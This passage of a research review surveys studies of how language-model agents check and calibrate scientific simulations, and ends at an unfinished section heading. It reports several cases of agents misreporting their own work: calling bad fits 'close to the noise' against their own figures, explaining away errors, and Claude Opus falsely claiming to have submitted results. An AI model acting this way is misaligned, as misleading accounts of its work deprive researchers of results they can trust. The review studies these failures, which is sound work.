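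These results come from programs averaging 58 lines, far shorter than a research code. The two experiments also used different models, so they don't show whether Gemini 3.7 would report as many false conflicts between the four views as the open models did. And many of the planted errors make the output grow without bound, which is easy to see once the program runs.

Errors that leave a normal-looking result can be harder to catch. Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *AI CFD Scientist*, planted 16 failures in fluid-flow simulations and had GPT-5.5 inspect images of the results. It caught all 12 cases with missing output, corrupted output or values of the wrong size. It caught only two of the four runs that the researchers had cut short, because they had sometimes also changed the planned end time to match, which made the run look complete. The test included only four sound simulations,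 too few to measure the rate of false alarms. A checker that wrongly rejects a third of sound simulations would still accept all four about one time in five.

### Knowing a correction and missing its absence

The best evidence on stronger models comes from calculations rather than simulations. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on medical physics problems, such as how long to run a radiotherapy beam to deliver a given dose. The models solved problems themselves and checked a colleague's answers, half of which contained one planted error. They saw either the colleague's full working or only the final number.

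Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the errors with false-alarm rates of 4% or less, whether or not they saw the working. Language models therefore don't necessarily have a high false-alarm rate. But most of the errors were large, with 55% changing the answer by more than a fifth. A simple program that did no calculation and only flagged unusual-looking results would have caught 37% of the errors.

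Nusrat then tested one subtler error. A radiotherapy beam weakens with distance as it spreads out. In these problems, the machine's output is known at a point slightly more than 100 cm from the source, but the target is at exactly 100 cm, where the beam is stronger. The calculation therefore needs a correction factor of ((100 + d)/100)², where d is the distance beyond 100 cm, in centimetres. For d = 1.5 this is 1.03, so someone who leaves it out runs the beam about 3% too long.

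GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheaper models, applied this correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. When it checked 20 worksheets that omitted the correction, it accepted 16 of them. This is perhaps the clearest case of a current model applying a rule itself but not noticing when somebody else has broken it. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 20 of its own calculations right and caught the omission in all 20 worksheets. But when it saw only the final numbers, it accepted 6 of 20 wrong ones and rejected 6 of 20 correct ones. In five of those six rejections, it proposed a figure calculated without the correction. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon caught every omission, both in the worksheets and from the final numbers alone. Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, so the test shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

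The main results also show that when errors are rare, most alarms can be false. When GPT-6 Luna saw only final numbers, it flagged 95% of the wrong ones and 12% of the correct ones. In a clinic where 100 of 10,000 calculations were wrong, it would raise 95 real alarms and 1,188 false ones, so about 7% of its alarms would be real. That share would be higher for first drafts of simulation code, where far more than 1% contain errors. In the test, all 18 of its false alarms also came with a wrong replacement value, so a user who accepted one would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

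### When an agent reviews its own simulation

An agent that runs simulations usually has to review its own work, whereas Nusrat's models were checking somebody else's. *GS-Agent* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a written description into a moving 3D scene by writing code for a physics engine. One agent plans the scene, gives tasks to two others, receives a video of the simulation and decides whether it needs more work.

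This review can be effective. When water leaked out of an imported bathtub model, the system detected the leak, patched the corners and checked the result. In other cases, the agent wrongly concluded that a video matched its plan. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "context contamination". The agent's input includes its own long, detailed plans for how the video should look, and these can lead it to conclude that the simulation followed the plan without properly examining the video. The agent also sometimes detected a failure but misidentified the cause. For example, it might keep adjusting friction when the problem was an object's starting speed.

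This account comes from reading failed runs. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for how often it happens and did not compare the agent with one that had never seen the plan. They also note that current models are poor at judging motion in video, which could explain some of the same mistakes.

Work outside simulation gives their explanation some support. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples in which models, including GPT-5.2, carried errors from their earlier replies into later ones and avoided them when the researchers removed those replies from the context. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends having a fresh session review the finished work without the conversation that produced it. The Gemini models in *Solver to System* still had their first verdict in context when they ran the code, which may have made them slower to revise it. A direct test would give the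 same faulty simulation to two reviewers, only one of which had seen the plan.

### An error planted in the instructions

The closest of these experiments to real research is in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (Castro, Schuchert and colleagues, 2026). An agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had to follow a written guide to build a simulation of a porous electrode that converts carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. It built the simulation in five stages, and a person looked at the plots after each stage but did not read the code. The researchers planted four errors, each in a separate copy of the guide, and used an unaltered copy as a control. They told the agent to follow the guide exactly and to record any discrepancy it noticed.

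The agent caught two of the errors without help. One reversed the flow at a boundary, which made the equations impossible to solve. The other was a mistake in units that made some transport coefficients thirty times too large. The agent needed a hint to find the third error, a missing term in a conservation law.

It never found the fourth error. The guide left out a correction for the porous material, in which dissolved substances diffuse more slowly than in open liquid. The same mistake had occurred by accident in an earlier version of the guide and had changed the rate of diffusion by a factor of 3.54. The planted version caused no visible failure. The solver converged at every stage, and electric charge was conserved to within a few parts in 100 billion.

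The only warning sign was that the voltage drop across the liquid was at the very bottom of the expected range. The agent attributed this to the liquid's high conductivity, which does reduce the voltage drop. But the conductivity was too high because of the missing correction, so the agent had used one consequence of the error to explain away another. The researchers could identify this as a rationalisation only because they knew which error they had planted.

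Castro and colleagues conclude that detection depended on whether the guide contradicted itself, not on how serious the error was. For example, another passage in the guide gave the correct sign for the reversed flow, but nothing in the guide conflicted with leaving out the missing correction. Each error was tested in only one build, so this pattern is plausible but not established. The instruction to follow the guide exactly may also have discouraged the agent from questioning it.

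A fitting step in the build hid the error further. The agent adjusted the reaction's parameters until the simulation matched laboratory measurements, which compensated for most of the excess diffusion. The finished simulation reproduced the measured curve well, but its fitted exchange current density, which sets the basic speed of the reaction, was 41% lower than in every other build. The match could not reveal the mistake because the agent had fitted the simulation to those same measurements.

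## Experiments with a simulator that lacks part of the physics

Fitting a simulation to measurements can hide missing physics, as it did with Castro and colleagues' electrode. Running the program or comparing the code with the equation often reveals a reversed sign. But if the equation itself leaves out an effect, the code can be correct and the fit close while the fitted material properties are wrong. Recent experiments test whether language models notice the missing effect and, when they do, whether they can still measure the properties correctly.

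### Why more data can make the answer worse

The standard statistical account of this problem comes from Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*. In a later set of lecture slides, O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, explained it with an example from that work. A machine turns effort x into work y. The simulator assumes that work is proportional to effort:

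y = βx

The efficiency β is a physical property of the machine, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine also loses some work to friction, which the simulator leaves out:

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 4, an ideal machine would produce 2.6 units of work, but the real one produces 2.17. An engineer who doesn't know about the friction measures the work at various efforts, with some random error, and fits a straight line to find β. The table shows the result for three ranges of effort, with the standard deviation in brackets.

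| Number of measurements | Efforts from 0.1 to 2 | Efforts from 0.1 to 4 | Efforts from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, 91 measurements give a 95% range of about 0.547 to 0.595, which excludes the true value. More measurements only narrow the range around 0.565, so the engineer becomes more certain of a wrong answer. The error is hard to see on the graph because the real curve is almost straight.

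Statisticians call the difference between the real system and a simulator that uses the true parameter values model discrepancy. An obvious remedy is to add an unknown function δ(x) to the equation to represent it:

y = βx + δ(x) + random error

However, the data cannot then determine β, because some δ(x) makes the equation match the machine perfectly whether the engineer supposes that β is 0.5 or 0.8. When O'Hagan added a general-purpose δ(x), the range for β became much wider and stopped shrinking as data accumulated, but it still did not include 0.65. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) confirms that no amount of data can separate β from δ(x) without assumptions about the form of the simulator's error.

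The engineer therefore needs to know something about the missing effect, such as that friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort increases. Later methods also rely on assumptions. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, point out that the best-fitting value, which one popular method takes as its target, may differ from the physical value. Their own method requires the user to state in advance the simulator's average error over chosen parts of the data, with zero as the default. The default would be false for this machine because friction only reduces the work.

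The table also suggests a more practical remedy, which is to measure only at small efforts. Friction matters least there, so the estimate is closest to 0.65. If the engineer used only efforts between 0 and 0.2, unlimited data would give 0.645. Random error matters more at small efforts because they produce little work, but someone who can choose the measurements can often find conditions in which the flawed simulator is nearly right.

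### A heated plate and a flawed simulator

Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, tested whether language models would do this. The three researchers, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave agents a standard laboratory problem. A heater warms the front of a plate of unknown material, and the back loses heat to the air. From temperature readings, the agent must estimate three properties:

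- the conductivity, or how easily heat flows through the material
- the heat capacity, or how much heat it stores
- the heat-loss coefficient, or how fast the back loses heat to the air.

For each property, the agent gives an estimate and a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. It also predicts the readings from an experiment it isn't allowed to run, with three times the permitted heating power and duration.

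The agent starts with the data from one experiment and may design four more, choosing the heater's power and timing, the duration and the positions of the thermometers. It can run the supplied simulator at any resolution within a computing budget and use a tool to fit the three properties to the data. Like the engineer's range for β, the ranges the tool returns are calculated on the assumption that the simulator is right. The agent can also inspect the misfit at each data point and run three ready-made diagnostics, one of which compares results at different heating powers.

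The "real" plate is also a simulation, so the researchers know its true properties exactly. It uses a much finer grid than the agent's simulator and, in many tasks, includes physics that the agent's simulator lacks. Each of these tasks has one of four hidden effects, and for each effect there are conditions in which the agent's simulator still works.

| Missing effect | How an agent can measure around it |
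|---|---|
| The conductivity changes with temperature | Heat the plate gently, so that its temperature hardly changes |
| The front face radiates heat | Heat gently and keep the experiment short |
| A glued joint inside the plate resists the flow of heat | Put thermometers inside the plate and use readings from either side of the joint |
| The sides of the plate lose heat | Keep the experiment short, so that it ends before the losses matter |

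Gentle heating alone does not remove the errors caused by a joint or by heat loss through the sides. Halving the power halves the temperature drop across a joint, but it also halves every other temperature rise in the plate, so the joint distorts the result by the same proportion. Heat loss through the sides scales in the same way. Gentle heating only partly helps with radiation, because at small temperature rises radiation still acts like an ordinary heat loss proportional to the rise.

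In other tasks the physics is right but the default solver settings are too coarse, or the data cannot determine all three properties. Some tasks offer a choice of simulators, which may not include the right one. About 30% of the tasks are controls with nothing wrong, so an agent gains nothing by always distrusting the simulator.

In an example with a glued joint, the simulator's best fit looks almost perfect on a graph, but the conductivity it gives is 12% too low. The only sign of a problem is that the small differences between the fit and the data form a pattern and reach about 25 times the thermometers' random error. An agent that compares these differences with the random error therefore has plenty of evidence that the simulator is missing something.

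### Scoring a stated range

An agent could make its ranges contain the truth by making them enormous. Weston and colleagues therefore used the interval score, which rewards ranges that are both narrow and right. If l and u are the ends of the range and y is the true value, all as base-10 logarithms, the score is

(u − l) + 40 × (the distance from y to the nearest end, if y is outside the range)

Lower scores are better. The score uses logarithms, so it depends on ratios, and a 10% error counts the same for a good conductor as for a poor one. The paper gives these examples for a true conductivity of 0.70.

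| Stated range | Contains the truth? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68–0.72 | yes | 0.025 |
| 0.35–1.40 | yes | 0.60 |
| 0.80–1.75 | no | 2.66 |
| 1.15–1.25 | no | 8.66 |

The first score equals the width, log(0.72/0.68). In the last row the width is only 0.036, but the lower end misses the true value by log(1.15/0.70), or 0.2156. Multiplying that miss by 40 adds 8.62 to the score.

Because of the factor of 40, an agent gets the best expected score by reporting the range it believes has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Moving the upper end outward by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, but if the true value lies beyond that end, it also reduces the penalty by 40 times that amount. The move is therefore worth making only when the chance that the true value lies beyond the upper end exceeds 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves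 a 2.5% chance on each side.

### How nine models did

Nine models attempted 93 tasks three times each, for a total of 2,511 episodes. The researchers generated these tasks after they finished developing the benchmark and kept them secret. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator lacked some of the real physics and the agent had no correct alternative to choose.

The table shows coverage at each model's default settings. Coverage is the share of stated ranges that contained the true value, and it should be near 95% for well-calibrated 95% ranges. The last column shows how often the model correctly named the missing effect in its conclusions.

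| Model | Nothing wrong | Solver too coarse | Missing physics | Named the missing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 100% | 94% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 56% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 100% | 49% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 37% | 39% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96% | 83% | 38% | 14% |
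| Gemma 4 31B | 88% | 37% | 22% | 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 90% | 77% | 20% | 0% |

The three Claude 5.5 models handled coarse solvers perfectly but were often confidently wrong when physics was missing. The three lowest-scoring models, all open-weight, had coverage of only 20% to 38%. Fable and Astra, the two strongest models, largely avoided confident errors on these tasks without giving vaguer answers. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with about 17% for Opus, and its ranges were no wider.

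In many of these tasks, the models had also been warned by instructions to give ranges that reflected "any inadequacy of the supplied model". Opus's coverage was 66% on a group of tasks with that wording and 58% on a similar group without it.

In every episode with missing physics, Astra and all the current Claude models gave ranges that contained the result of the forbidden experiment. This only shows that the ranges were wide enough, but a reviewer who checked only the prediction question would have accepted a model whose conductivity was badly wrong.

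### Gentle heating

Weston and colleagues compare Astra and Opus on one practice task, in which the conductivity of a plate rises with temperature. The models had to estimate the conductivity at room temperature, which is 0.70, using a simulator that treats conductivity as constant. Opus heated the plate strongly in every experiment, so each fit gave the higher conductivity of a hot plate. It reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Astra's interval score for this property was about 100 times better.

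Opus had enough data to do nearly as well. Extending a straight line through the results of its two fits back to zero heating gives 0.71. Opus had evidence that the answer depended on how strongly it heated the plate, but it reported a value between the two results.

This was a single task, and an average conductivity over the experiment's temperatures is arguably a reasonable answer too. But the same difference appears on a larger scale in the records of the main test. When physics was missing, Astra ran an experiment at half the initial power or less in 70% of episodes, compared with 8% for Opus. Astra almost always based its final answer on one dataset, which the simulator typically fitted to within 1.4 times the noise. Opus usually combined datasets that the simulator could not fit, and its typical misfit was 21 times the noise.

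Astra also had methods for the other missing effects. On one task with a joint, it found an unexpectedly large temperature drop between a quarter and half of the way through the plate, and calculated the conductivity from readings outside that region. Fable used many of the same methods, running short experiments in 64% of episodes and low-power ones in 50%.

A low-power experiment helps only if the agent then uses it properly. Sonnet 5.5 ran one in 48 episodes (42%). In 37 of these, it still based its answer on data that the simulator fitted badly, and coverage in those 37 episodes was 49%.

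### Naming the cause and correcting for it

An agent can identify the missing physics and still report the wrong conductivity, or report the right conductivity without identifying the missing physics. So the researchers scored identification separately. Opus 5.5 and Astra read every model's conclusions, without knowing which model wrote them, and judged whether they named the missing physics. The two judges agreed on 98% of the conclusions, but nobody checked their verdicts against human ones.

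When Opus named the missing effect, its ranges contained the true value 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained the true value every time it named the effect and 82% of the time when it did not. A correct diagnosis therefore helped, but it did not guarantee a correct range and was not always needed for one.

The 82% mostly reflects one kind of flaw. Astra failed to name the effect in about 39 of its 114 episodes, and 32 of those involved heat loss through the sides, which it identified only once in 33 attempts. Its coverage on side loss was still 85%, compared with 35% for Opus, which never identified the heat loss. Astra often ran short experiments, which keep side losses small whether or not the agent knows about them.

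For someone who needs the conductivity, a correct value matters more than a good explanation. A grader who marked only the explanations would credit Opus for many answers with wrong numbers and mark Astra down for many with right ones. The grader would also need a way to catch false explanations, such as the wrong claims about mechanisms that agents made in a study of particle detectors.

### What a hint can change

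To test whether Opus knew how to correct for missing physics but had not thought of doing so, the researchers added one of three hints to the instructions for the Claude 5.5 models. The first was general scientific advice, such as looking for patterns in the misfit. The second was a warning that the fitting tool's ranges assume a correct simulator, with an instruction to widen them by the possible error. The third was a description of Astra's strategy, which is to find conditions where the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits the data from those conditions, and rely on those data.

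The second hint had almost no effect. Opus's coverage rose from 62% to 63%, and no model's interval score detectably improved. The general advice gave Opus a small gain and did not detectably help the other models.

The third hint improved interval scores by a factor of 2.5 for Opus, 1.6 for Sonnet and 1.8 for Haiku. Coverage rose by only 4 points for Opus and 7 for Haiku, and did not rise for Sonnet. The models' estimates came closer to the truth, but their ranges also narrowed, so the truth still often fell outside them. The researchers wrote this hint after studying how Astra handled the same tasks, which could have given the hint an advantage on them, but it helped about as much on a new set of tasks the researchers had not seen.

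The hint worked best where one simple action was enough. For conductivity that changes with temperature, Opus's coverage rose from 73% to 98%. For side loss, its coverage was 35% without the hint and 32% with it, even though the hint mentioned shorter experiments. For radiation, Opus's typical error fell from about 11% to 4%, but coverage did not improve. According to Weston and colleagues, the models heated gently but did not also shorten the experiment.

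### What more reasoning can change

Raising the reasoning effort affected Opus much more than any hint did. The next table shows results on the tasks with missing physics. Tokens are the word fragments a model writes, including those in its reasoning.

| Model and setting | Coverage | Named the missing effect | Typical tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, default | 62% | 35% | 3,500 |
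| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 76% | 65% | 5,100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 97% | 92% | 47,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 93% | 93% | 75,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 94% | 66% | 3,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 100% | 71% | 19,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 80% | 45% | 2,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 99% | 89% | 20,800 |
| Gemma 4 31B, default | 22% | 0% | 800 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 21% | 3% | 8,200 |

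At maximum effort, Opus's interval score was 23 times better than at its default, and the test could no longer detect a difference from Astra's default. Opus evidently had the ability but did not show it at its default setting. Its coverage was lower at maximum effort than at extra high, mainly because long reasoning used up the token limit and some episodes ended without a submission, which counted as misses. Across all the tasks run at maximum effort, 33 episodes ended without a submission, and in 16 of them Opus's output included a false claim that it had submitted its results.

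Opus mostly recovered by working out which of its existing data to trust and by stating ranges that better reflected its uncertainty. At maximum effort, it used Astra's method of running a low-power experiment in only 18% of episodes.

Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse Glimmer did not improve detectably at their highest reasoning settings. This is a weak test for Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer, which wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as many tokens as at their defaults, but Gemma wrote ten times as many. Qwen wrote about 70,000 tokens per episode at its default, nearly as many as Opus at maximum, but its coverage was 38%. Long reasoning therefore helps only some models. The ranking at default settings also partly reflects how much reasoning each company's default allows, since Fable did worse than Astra when it wrote about as few tokens.

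All 93 tasks concern heat flowing through a plate, so models might do better or worse with other physics. Weston and colleagues also tested no people. An experienced thermal engineer would probably know to heat gently, but nobody has measured how often one would catch a hidden joint with only four experiments. The closest baseline is a simple scripted procedure that first fixed the solver, then widened its ranges by comparing fits to early and late data. Its coverage was 47% on practice tasks with both a coarse solver and missing physics. On similar tasks in the main test, coverage was 72% for Opus at its default setting and 41% for Qwen.

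### A motor that creates energy

The agents in the plate experiments were given a flawed simulator, but those in Frochte and Schmidt's *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) had to build one themselves. Each agent received a short description of a device and noisy measurements of its behaviour. It had to assemble a simulation from standard parts in Modelica, a language for describing physical systems, and fit it to the data. Sixteen language models started on a series of four simulated devices followed by a real magnetic switch. Seven failed to match the data to within the noise on any of the first three devices, so only the other nine went on to the fourth device and the switch.

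One of the devices was a battery-powered electric motor driving a load. In such a motor, the same constant k relates the voltage that the spinning motor generates to its speed, v = kω, and the torque to the current, τ = ki. The motor converts electrical power vi = kωi into mechanical power τω = kωi. These are equal, so energy is conserved, because both equations use the same k.

Qwen3.8, the smallest model to reach this device, built this part from separate blocks and fitted the voltage and torque constants independently. It got 0.614 for the voltage constant and 1.158 for the torque constant, so its simulated motor delivers 1.89 times as much power as it takes in. In one 20-second experiment, 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy became 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

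The fit was excellent, with a misfit of at most 1.03 times the noise, and the simulation also passed five further experiments that the agent had never seen. More data of the same kind could not have revealed the error. The current i follows the equation

L di/dt = U − Ri − kω

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance and L the inductance. Dividing U, R, L and the voltage constant by the same number leaves the current unchanged, and the torque constant then leaves the speed unchanged too. The agent had in effect divided all four by about 1.87. A comparison of power in and power out exposes the mistake immediately.

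In its report, the agent acknowledged the problem but claimed that the data required it. This is a rationalisation, because two equal constants fit the data equally well, as the agent could have found by trying them. Of the 68 simulations with a motor that Frochte and Schmidt could run, only this one created energy.

More often, agents failed by delivering a simulation that did not fit. The nine models that continued past the third device had 58 failed runs on the simulated devices. In 39 of them, the misfit was too large even on the data that the agent had used for fitting, typically about 3.6 times the noise. The agents knew the noise level and had calculated the misfit, so they could have noticed the problem by dividing the misfit by the noise.

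Frochte and Schmidt examined the agents' reports on these 39 runs. In 23, the agent mentioned an excessive misfit or a limitation of its simulation but delivered the simulation anyway, often explaining the misfit away as due to the noise or the permitted parts. In another 10, it described the fit as close to the noise although its own figures contradicted this. For the two simplest devices, the usual cause of the misfit was instead that the agents had joined the recorded input values with straight lines, which turned sudden steps into ramps. They did this in 17 of the 22 badly fitting runs on those devices and in none of the 38 successful ones.

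The researchers then repeated some of the worst combinations of model and device, but told the agents how small the misfit had to be. Of these runs, 13 of 24 succeeded, compared with none of nine under the original wording, and no agent described an excessive misfit as close to the noise. This instruction probably worked better than the request for wider ranges in the plate experiment because an agent can check a misfit against a stated limit but cannot look up how far missing physics has shifted a conductivity. Even when agents identified a bad fit, they did not always find the cause.

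A good fit may also fail to identify the mechanism. For the battery-powered motor, a model with friction that grows with speed and one with constant friction both fitted the data to within 1.03 times the noise. A careful statistical comparison favours the first, which is correct, but an engineer who only checked whether the fit was good enough would accept either.

### Statistical programs that run and misdescribe the data

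In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in probabilistic programs, which describe how random data might have arisen and estimate the unknown quantities behind them. These failures involve a wrong statistical assumption rather than a wrong physical law. For example, a program might assume that the number of faults per day follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If the real counts average 4 but have a variance of 12, the program will run without an error, but the uncertainty ranges it reports will be much too narrow.

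Nine models each wrote 45 programs from neutral descriptions. Among the programs that ran, the share with a serious mismatch with the data ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 47% for GPT-4o-mini. The unit tests could not catch these mismatches because they checked only that a program ran and returned numbers of the right form.

Xu and colleagues compared these tests with checks that statisticians already use. One such check generates artificial data from the fitted program and compares features such as the spread or the largest value with those of the real data. In the Poisson example, the artificial counts would have a variance near 4, far below the real 12. On 200 programs with planted errors, a set of these checks caught 62% without a correct program for comparison, 78% when it could also try a small library of standard models, and 88% when the correct program was available. Each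 version wrongly flagged about 2% of sound programs.

One check generates data from the program's own assumptions and tests whether the program can recover the values used to generate that data. On its own, this check was nearly useless, flagging 5% of the faulty programs and 5% of the sound ones. A program with a wrong assumption can pass it, just as a rod simulation that omits heat loss to the air passes a refinement check.

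The researchers also gave models different kinds of feedback on 98 of the faulty programs that models had written, and counted how many they repaired. This part of the study used the seven more capable program-writing models.

| Feedback | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| All unit tests passed | 36% |
| The program may be wrong | 46% |
| A review by another language model | 71% |
| Results of the statistical checks | 84% |

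Xu and colleagues conclude that passing tests gives a model false confidence and discourages repair. This is plausible, but their "no feedback" baseline included a warning that the program might be wrong. That warning therefore accounts for part of the difference between 36% and 46%, and the study does not show how models behave without either a warning or a reassurance.

The statistical checks can also miss unphysical results, because they compare only a program's predictions with the data. They would have passed the motor that creates energy, since its current and speed were right.

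## Comparisons of agents' explanations with their own data

Frochte and Schmidt showed that an agent was wrong to claim that the data required its simulated motor to create energy. Few studies check an agent's explanation of a result against the agent's own numbers. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) does this for a particle detector and provides the most direct evidence so far that agents rationalise simulation results.

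### Muons, electrons and a light sensor in the ice

Fast charged particles give off a faint flash, called Cherenkov light, as they pass through ice. Eulig used Geant4, a standard program for simulating particles in matter, to model a light sensor buried in a glacier. Agents had to find out whether the arrival times of photons at this one sensor could distinguish muons from electrons.

The two particles should look different. A muon in this simulation travels 100 to 200 metres and emits light at an angle of about 42 degrees all along its track. Only a short stretch of the track shines directly at the sensor, so the light from that stretch arrives almost at once. An electron produces a shower of other particles within a few metres, and the shower's light spreads in all directions and arrives over a longer time. A muon's light should therefore begin with a sharper front. The early-photon fraction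 measures this:

early fraction = photons that arrive within 1 nanosecond of the first ÷ all photons in the event

Each agent could run up to six simulations, each with 50 particles of one type passing the sensor at a distance of 10 to 25 metres. Claude Opus 4.6 completed five episodes under each of four prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed one episode per prompt.

Eulig coded an episode as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if recomputing the agent's main result from its data confirmed it but the agent's explanation failed. An explanation failed if the data contradicted the mechanism, or if the agent stated a general rule that did not hold in its data at another distance.

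| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | no | no |
| Five compulsory steps, including a search for errors | 0 of 5 | yes | yes |
| Definition of the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | no | no |
| Background that includes a false claim | 1 of 5 | yes | no |

The totals are 4 of 20 episodes for Claude and 3 of 8 for Gemini. An earlier abstract of the paper gave 4 of 8 for Gemini. The extra episode is probably Gemini Pro's answer to the open question, in which it claimed an almost complete separation at 10 metres although its measure was barely better than guessing. The current version treats that episode as simply a wrong result.

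### A time window that changed length

In all three faulty Claude reports on the open question, the agent mistakenly computed the early fraction over the first 20% to 25% of the event's duration instead of over a fixed time. Electrons then scored higher than muons at 10 metres. The agents attributed this to the electron's compact shower, which they said makes its light arrive in a sharper front. A fixed window gives the opposite order on the same events.

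| Window | Distance | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part of the event's duration | 10 m | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| First part of the event's duration | 25 m | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First nanosecond | 10 m | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| First nanosecond | 17 m | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The agents' version depends on the number of photons. At 10 metres, a typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. Suppose the light from both particles had the same timing, with 49 photons in 50 arriving within 40 nanoseconds and the other arriving at 200 nanoseconds. An event with 114 photons would contain at least one late photon 90% of the time (1 − 0.98¹¹⁴), compared with 25% for an event with 14 photons. A late photon stretches the event to 200 nanoseconds, so its first quarter lasts 50 nanoseconds and contains nearly all the light. Without a late photon, the first quarter lasts at most 10 nanoseconds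 and contains much less of it. Electrons would therefore seem to have a sharper front even though the timing was identical. At 25 metres, both particles produced about four photons per event, and the difference disappeared.

The fraction of photons in the fixed window also depends slightly on the number of photons, because the first photon always falls inside the window. This adds about 0.07 to a typical muon's fraction at 10 metres and less than 0.01 to an electron's, which is too little to explain the gap between 0.37 and 0.17. At 25 metres the first photon contributes about a quarter, and the fixed window no longer separates the particles reliably.

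None of the three agents tried a fixed window, although they already had the data. They noticed that the difference faded with distance and limited their claims accordingly. Their explanation still counts as a rationalisation because they never tested whether the front was sharper, but it is a mild case, and a person could easily misread the same numbers.

### Episode 19

The background in the fourth prompt said that arrival times should be more spread out for muons, because their light comes from many points along a track, and that electrons should produce more early light. The second claim is false. All five Claude agents computed the fraction of early light, saw that it was higher for muons, and rejected the claim.

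The agent in episode 19 then had to choose the best measure and explain why it worked. It chose the spread of arrival times and rejected the early fraction, claiming that muons scored higher at some distances and electrons at others. In its own table, the early fraction was higher for muons at all three distances (0.365 against 0.170 at 10 metres, 0.365 against 0.200 at 20 metres and 0.363 against 0.338 at 25 metres). The agent also wrote that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons at 10 metres, where this effect should separate the particles best.

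Eulig concludes that an agent can report its evidence honestly and still get the mechanism wrong in the same episode. The prompt may have contributed. It told the agents to check the direction of both differences, and the agent did so. But it also supplied the explanation based on track geometry, which the agent repeated without testing. Eulig's data show that this explanation is mostly wrong. Removing the latest 5% of photons in each event reduces the muons' average spread at 10 metres from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds, so most of the spread comes from a few late photons.

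Gemini 2.5 Flash's report under the same prompt is a clearer case of explaining away. The agent found that muons had the larger spread at 10 and 20 metres but the smaller one at 25 metres. It attributed the reversal to "increased photon scattering" and still called the spread "a robust indicator". When Eulig pooled the data from all the episodes, muons had the larger spread at 25 metres too, so the reversal was a chance fluctuation rather than a physical effect.

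### Testing a mechanism at another distance

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check for agents' explanations. A reviewer uses the explanation to predict what happens under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then compares the prediction with existing data or one new simulation. In episode 19, the explanation implies that muons have a much larger spread than electrons at 10 metres, but the spreads are 6.73 and 6.52, which contradicts it.

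This check flagged four of the seven faulty explanations. Eulig caught the other three, from the reports that used a window of changing length, by recomputing the early fraction with a fixed window. This second method requires knowing the right measure in advance, which is often impossible in new research. Eulig also designed both checks after coding the episodes, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch. A wrong mechanism can also pass if it happens to predict the right direction.

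The check could also produce false alarms. With only 50 particles of each type, muons had the smaller spread in 5 of 26 runs at 25 metres, although they had the larger spread in the pooled data. A reviewer who relied on one such run would have about a one-in-five chance of wrongly rejecting the claim that muons have the larger spread. More particles per run would reduce this risk.

The counts are too small to estimate how often agents rationalise. Six of Claude's 20 reports offered no mechanism, and five more came from the prompt that supplied the correct one. That leaves nine reports whose explanations could reasonably have been wrong, and four of them were. The five-step prompt produced no faulty explanations from Claude, but four of its five reports abandoned arrival times for other measures, mostly a simple photon count, and gave no mechanism.

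One person coded all the episodes after seeing them, and they all concerned a single detector. These weaknesses matter less for the individual cases, because anyone can recompute the numbers from the published data. The study therefore shows that agents sometimes defend explanations their own tables refute. It used models that were no longer the strongest by late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer ones.

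### Evidence that agents collect but do not use

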